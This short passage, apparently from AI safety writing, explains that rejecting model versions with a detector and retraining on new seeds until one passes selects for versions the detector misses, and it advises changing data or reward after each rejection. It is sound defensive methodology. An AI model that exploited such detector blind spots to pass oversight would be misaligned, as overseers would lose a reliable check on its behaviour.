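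Using a detector to reject versions also selects, to some extent, for versions it misses. A yes-or-no decision gives training far less information than a score on every example, but a developer who retrains with new seeds until a version passes is still selecting for versions that pass, whether or not the problem is gone. Each rejected version should therefore lead to a change in the data or the reward before the next attempt.
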